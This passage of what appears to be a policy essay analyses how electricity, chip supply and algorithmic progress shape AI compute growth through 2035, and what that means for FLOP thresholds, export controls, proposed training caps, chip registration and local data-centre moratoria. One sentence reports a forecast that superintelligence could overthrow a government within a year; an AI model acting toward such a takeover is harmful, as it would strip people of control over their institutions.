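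*Full automation* relies on Binder's calculation that an automated economy could double its electricity supply in four to five years and then grow faster. No supply chain from mine to power plant has yet run without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR thinks AI that could sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never arrive. The clearest early sign would be robots doing much of the work in factories that make robots. The world's stock of robots would then double in a year or two instead of six, and machine-tool output would rise sharply before electricity supply did.

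Compute growth slows from its present pace in every case. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Eight more years at 2.5-fold would multiply compute by about 1,500. At the assumed rate of chip improvement, that would take over 8,000 GW, more electricity than the whole world would use in 2035 on its present trend. Even if full automation began everywhere in 2030 and enlarged the electricity supply, AI would need close to half of it.

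The results depend as much on chips as on power plants. If computation per watt improved by 60 percent a year instead of 40, compute in the no-relief case would grow as fast as in the case with shorter lead times. AI may well contribute more by improving computation per watt than by shortening lead times, since chips and software are quicker to test than power plants.

Compute growth could also slow because of weak demand, and prices would help distinguish this from a resource shortage. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which suggests a shortage. If compute growth slowed while rental prices fell faster than chips improved, the likelier explanation would be that customers or investors had lost interest.

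### Whether better algorithms can replace compute

A company short of compute can first move what it has from other uses to training. Epoch AI has described AI's power use as split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. With that split, moving everything to training would triple training compute, but this would sustain fourfold annual growth for less than ten months and leave nothing for experiments or customers.

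Compute is growing fourfold a year and algorithms are improving threefold, so effective compute is growing twelvefold. If compute growth fell to 1.75-fold, algorithms would have to improve almost sevenfold a year to keep the same pace. That is far more than threefold, but doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would be more than enough, because two threefold gains in a year make a ninefold gain.

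The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI can speed up research this much. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a year ago, mostly because its researchers use AI. He also compares AI research to the kind of mathematics AI now excels at, where persistence and connecting known ideas matter more than new theory. Researchers had most of the ideas behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, before its publication in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented it two years earlier. Many AI systems working continuously might find such combinations much sooner.

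However, Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the company's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Automated research also uses a lot of compute. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026.

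Supporters of a *software-only singularity* think AI could improve very quickly even on a fixed stock of chips. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and their work more than doubles the software's efficiency again before ideas get harder to find, each round takes less time than the last. If each round yields less than a doubling, progress gradually slows. But doubling the number of researchers on the same chips halves the compute each has for experiments. An algorithm that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, and testing that takes a large training run.

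In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far researchers can substitute for compute, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the simpler model, more researchers could readily make up for less compute, but in the other, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, they could hardly do so at all. Also in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain from algorithms since 2012 came from changes that help more at larger scale, including the transformer. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore disappear if compute stops growing.

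Epoch AI expects slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments and slower AI progress. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so a gain like that of the six years after ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years. In the no-relief case, compute growth slows by a similar amount from the leading companies' present pace. But the essay also expresses doubt that training models to reason would create broad new abilities, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that doubt much less convincing.

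Better algorithms will probably make up for a good part of a mild slowdown in compute growth, because algorithms were improving quickly even before AI did much of the research. The evidence that they could replace compute growth for a decade is much weaker. A company could test this by giving AI researchers a fixed number of chips for a year and measuring whether their improvements speed up or slow down.

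### When full automation might arrive

In November 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed these questions with Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

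Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, in 2025, he said the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away, and Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. "Full automation" normally covers more than remote work, so Erdil has moved his estimate at least 15 years earlier in less than two years.

Others besides Kokotajlo take such early dates seriously. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Patel, the podcast's host, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

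If Erdil's median is right, automation will come too late to affect compute before 2035, so the cases without automation are the relevant ones. If Kokotajlo is right, the third case could begin around 2030 or earlier. Even then, AI that outperformed every expert would start with the factories, robots and power plants already built. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, a much easier task than winding a transformer.

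## What this implies for governance that relies on compute limits

Governments have adopted or considered several AI rules that apply to compute, and physical shortages affect these rules differently. Cheaper electricity would barely affect a law based on FLOP counts, but an end to the chip shortage could make export controls much harder to maintain. Better algorithms weaken some of the rules even if every supply problem remains.

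### Why governments regulate compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or talent. Inspectors can detect it, because large training runs need buildings full of machines. Suppliers can exclude a buyer by refusing to sell chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Regulators can count compute in chips or FLOP. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them.

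Compute is also a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. A developer knows how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but can't test the model's abilities until some training is done.

The compute thresholds in current laws are small by the standards of today's largest data centres. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run uses 97 GWh, which a 1 GW site could supply in four days. At the rates given earlier for a leading data centre, the run would cost about $100 million for chips and buildings and about $8 million for electricity. A power shortage can therefore limit how far the leading developers exceed 10^26 FLOP, but it won't keep them below that threshold.

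### Thresholds counted in FLOP

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no publicly known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block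 market access*.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. None of these laws caps how much compute a developer may use.

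A legal threshold counted in FLOP applies however cheap energy becomes. Free electricity would cut the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run by about 7 percent. Cheaper chips would let more companies train models that large, so regulators would have more models to supervise, but the threshold would still cover all of them. If chips and power stay scarce, fewer companies will cross the threshold, though the largest already have. Training Grok 4 used five times as much compute as the American threshold and fifty times as much as the European one.

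### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

If the compute needed for some ability starts at *C* and better algorithms reduce it by a factor of *r* each year, it drops below a threshold *T* after ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*r*) years.

Suppose training a model that can break into a power grid's control systems takes 10^27 FLOP today. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. The table applies that range and adds a case in which AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research.

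| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall per year | Years until below 10^26 FLOP | Years until below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 months (central estimate at double speed) | 8-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

On the central estimate, a company could train this model in early 2029 without crossing the American threshold. The real date could be later if much of the measured progress depends on growing scale, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. It could be earlier because developers can improve a finished model with far less compute than they used to train it.

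Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by a factor of almost three every year to keep covering models of the same ability. Yet *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed to raise the European threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. They also have a reasonable argument, since a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as those models grow, or it will eventually cover ordinary ones.

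After three years, the two aims would require thresholds more than a thousandfold apart if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. Keeping a fixed ability covered means lowering the threshold from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^24, while covering only the most advanced models means raising it to 6 × 10^27. If those runs grew only 1.5-fold a year, as total compute does in the case where AI brings no relief, the higher threshold would be about 3 × 10^26. Persistent scarcity would therefore narrow the gap to about 75-fold, making it easier for a single threshold to serve both aims.

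The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that a model is risky. That would spare harmless models above the threshold but would not address dangerous ones below it.

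A limit on electricity would weaken faster than a limit on FLOP, because computation per watt rises 40 percent a year on top of the gains from algorithms. To hold AI's abilities constant, governments would have to tighten an energy cap about fourfold every year. Wiesner and colleagues' proposal to cap the energy available to data centres may still make sense for protecting the grid or the climate.

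### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. Chinese companies found ways to use restricted chips without importing them. They rented computing from data centres in other countries, and they may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that those subsidiaries need a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

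A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be diverted from there. Qualifying American companies are exempt for those five countries, so one that can't get power in Virginia can still build in Malaysia.

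The chip shortage currently keeps the cost of these controls low for sellers, who can sell a chip denied to one buyer to another at a similar price. If supply caught up with demand, every refused licence would mean a lost sale, and manufacturers would have more reason to lobby against the rules. Officials would also have far more chips to track, and could be overwhelmed if the shortage eased before they had time to hire inspectors and set up reporting.

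Cheap energy helps a country under export controls slightly, because the country can run less efficient chips. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a large Huawei system needed about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's comparable one. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so that would raise the total by only about 9 percent. A country with plenty of power plants can easily accept this. Its main problem is making enough chips, which more electricity doesn't solve.

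Export controls on chips depend on chipmaking staying difficult. If AI and robots let any large country build its own advanced chip factories within a few years, the United States would lose most of its ability to deny anyone compute. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives some reason to think this won't happen in the next decade, at least while people still do the physical work. In that case, the controls could remain effective long after the power shortage ends. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, as critics have warned since the first rules.

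### Proposed international caps on training

A cap would forbid the largest training runs instead of attaching duties to them. No government has adopted one, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training and another on how fast AI systems may run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty the same year. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

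The two proposals would need different kinds of inspection. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP on H100s takes about 970 GWh, so finishing within months would require a site large enough to see from space. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes. No grid operator would notice that, so inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory onwards. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is why the draft treaty can exempt smaller groups of chips.

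Under persistent scarcity, members would give up less under a cap like Aguirre's, because they couldn't have expanded as fast as they wanted anyway. Verification would also be easier with fewer new sites and chips. If shortages eased slowly, members would give up more every year but could improve their inspections over time. A cap would be hardest to maintain under rapid automation, because chip factories could spread to countries outside the agreement, and a member that left could build up its computing capacity quickly.

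Algorithmic progress would weaken a cap, as it weakens any other threshold. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. That restriction would be much harder to verify, because the research doesn't require special facilities. However, a strict cap might itself slow this research, because developers could no longer test new algorithms on large models.

### Permits, grid connections and moratoria

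Local governments cannot limit how much compute a developer uses, but they can refuse permission to build a data centre. In 2026, American voters decided 47 ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Hollis, Maine, will vote on a data centre measure on 8 December.

City councils have also restricted data centres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that on 9 November the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, unanimously extended its moratorium until 30 June 2027. Until then the city won't accept applications for rezoning or building permits to build, expand or operate data centres. Memphis, which already had a temporary pause, is drafting permanent rules.

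States could have a much larger effect. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 35 percent of the 34 governors whose victories were clear the day after the election support bans or moratoria. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called on the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Texas has such a long queue of large power users that even a short pause there could affect more projects than all the local votes combined. But campaign positions aren't yet law, and governors may settle for making developers pay more.

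As long as the supply of memory chips limits how many AI servers the world can add, a community that refuses a data centre mostly changes where the servers go. A refusal matters more when power is the tighter limit, because the next suitable site may have a five-year queue for power. If automation made power plants and chips quick to build, permission could become the main limit on new data centres. Communities would then have more influence over AI's growth than they do now, but only in countries that let them refuse.

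These moratoria are poorly suited to making AI safer, and few of their supporters have that aim. Residents object to electricity bills, water use and noise. A moratorium in Edmond stops a data centre for hospital records as well as one for training advanced AI, while owners of existing data centres elsewhere can still train whatever they like.

Rules on efficiency don't limit compute either. EU law requires data centres to report their power usage effectiveness (total energy divided by computing energy). *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) points out that operators can improve this ratio while using more energy. For example, a site with 100 MW of computing equipment and a ratio of 1.36, roughly the European average, draws 136 MW. If its owner triples the equipment and lowers the ratio to 1.21, the site draws 363 MW.

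### Data centres that leave the grid

Limits that work through grid connections apply only to data centres that connect to the grid. A site powered by its own gas turbines doesn't need to join the connection queue, pay for grid upgrades or cut its power use when the grid is under strain.

Some rules even encourage data centres to generate their own power. In August 2026 Delaware's governor signed a law that requires them to do so over a ten-year period, from sources that meet the state's clean-energy standards, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026). Another bill that the legislature passed this summer would make data centres the first to lose power in a blackout unless they generate their own, News From The States reported. Both measures are sensible ways to protect other customers, but a state that later wanted to slow AI by restricting grid power would have less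 influence over sites that generate their own.

Only a limited number of sites can leave the grid for now. Howden, the insurance broker, calculates that to keep data centres at their present share of American grid capacity until 2030, up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 GW, would have to come from elsewhere. Arshad reports that Howden considers this unlikely, and the wait for turbines supports that view. If turbines or solar panels with batteries became much easier to get, grid rules would quickly lose influence.

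Governments would still have other ways to regulate these sites. A gas plant needs a fuel supply and usually an air-pollution permit, and Edmond's moratorium applies to the building wherever its power comes from. Orbital data centres would avoid local permits, but their owners would still need launch licences and chips. Controls on chips are therefore a more dependable way to limit compute itself than controls on electricity.

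### Deliberate and accidental limits

Current shortages are already slowing AI, although no one decided that they should. According to *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026), nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation by June. People worried about the speed of AI development may see this slowdown as a substitute for regulation.

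A power shortage is a poor substitute for a legal limit on compute, because it limits dangerous and harmless uses alike. A legislator can exempt medical research from a limit, or apply it only to models above a certain size. In a shortage, each company decides what to give up. It might drop a free chatbot and keep the automated research that builds its next model, which is probably the opposite of what a regulator would choose. Companies that reserved turbines and chips early also have an advantage in a shortage, whether or not they are careful.

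A government can raise a deliberate compute limit in steps and require safety tests before each one, but a shortage ends when supply arrives, even if no one is ready. Suppose delays hold the world's AI compute constant for two years, and the postponed data centres then open within a few months and triple it. On the central estimate, algorithms would have become eight times as efficient in the meantime. Developers could then do 24 times as much as before the delay, and most of the new data centres would have opened too close together for regulators to study the effects of each increase.

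Accidental limits are also useless in negotiations. The United States can offer to stop training models above a certain size if China does the same, but it can't offer to keep its shortage of electrical transformers. The shortage may not even slow both countries equally, because China makes more transformers and other electrical equipment than any other country.

### What governments could do with the time

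One view is that governments should use the present shortage to build monitoring and reach agreements. The largest sites are few and easy to see, and a handful of companies make the memory and advanced chips. Buyers already wait months or years for delivery, so registering each chip would add little delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down, with outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Companies may find a common limit easier to accept while none of them can expand freely.

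Registration could also cover most of the world's AI chips fairly soon. Registration that began in 2028 and applied only to new chips would cover at least 53 percent of AI power capacity by 2035 if AI brings no relief, and at least 83 percent if lead times shorten. The shares would be higher in practice, because owners will retire most of the older chips by then. Faster growth makes unregistered chips a smaller part of the total, provided that the new factories belong to companies that take part.

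The usual reply is that a shortage makes governments less willing to give anything up, because they see compute as a strategic resource and are competing to secure it. Kennedy, for example, wants the United States and its allies to cooperate on building more power for AI, and argues that the countries able to supply it will win the race. Politicians may also feel less urgency if growth appears to be slowing by itself. These are good reasons to doubt that agreements will come easily, but weaker objections to monitoring, which governments can begin without agreeing on any limit.

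Others object that limiting compute would delay AI's help with energy. If AI could bring a cheap power source or better batteries a few years sooner, a strict cap would mean more fuel burnt and more people left without electricity. Schmidt used a similar argument for betting on AI rather than constraining it. The argument is strongest for full automation, since robots that can build power plants would probably need very capable general models, which take a lot of compute to train.

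Much of AI's present work on energy needs very little compute, however. ElementsClaw's search for superconductors took 28 hours of GPU time, which is at most about a millionth of 10^26 FLOP, although the agent also depends on a language model that took far more compute to train. Laws that require safety plans and incident reports don't stop anyone from training a model for a steelworks or a fusion experiment. The objection therefore counts against strict caps and broad moratoria, but hardly against the thresholds now in law. Even a cap could exempt specialised scientific models, though inspectors would have to check that they were specialised.

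Some argue that compute is becoming a worse basis for rules and that governments should regulate developers or models' abilities instead. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating developers. Their reasons were that a company's spending on AI research doesn't fall when its algorithms improve, and that many risks come from how the whole company works, including its security and its use of unreleased models. The states' $500 million revenue test already moves partway toward this approach. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft Senate bill would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models.

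Compute thresholds become less effective as dangerous models take less compute to train, and a rule based on company size would miss such a model if a small company trained it. Testing models' abilities avoids this problem, but regulators can't test every model, and tests come after training, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. A study for the European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely people use a model. That would help with problems such as bias that become serious through wide use, but it could miss a model that is dangerous even with one user.

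Compute remains the best advance warning of a very large model, so it makes sense to keep it as one of several triggers for regulation. A law could cover any developer that exceeds a compute threshold, spends more than a set amount on AI research, or has a model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. A company whose efficient algorithm kept it below the compute threshold could still meet one of the other criteria. Regulators could also retest a sample of models just below the compute threshold each year and lower the threshold when some prove dangerous, so that they would not have to guess how fast algorithms are improving.
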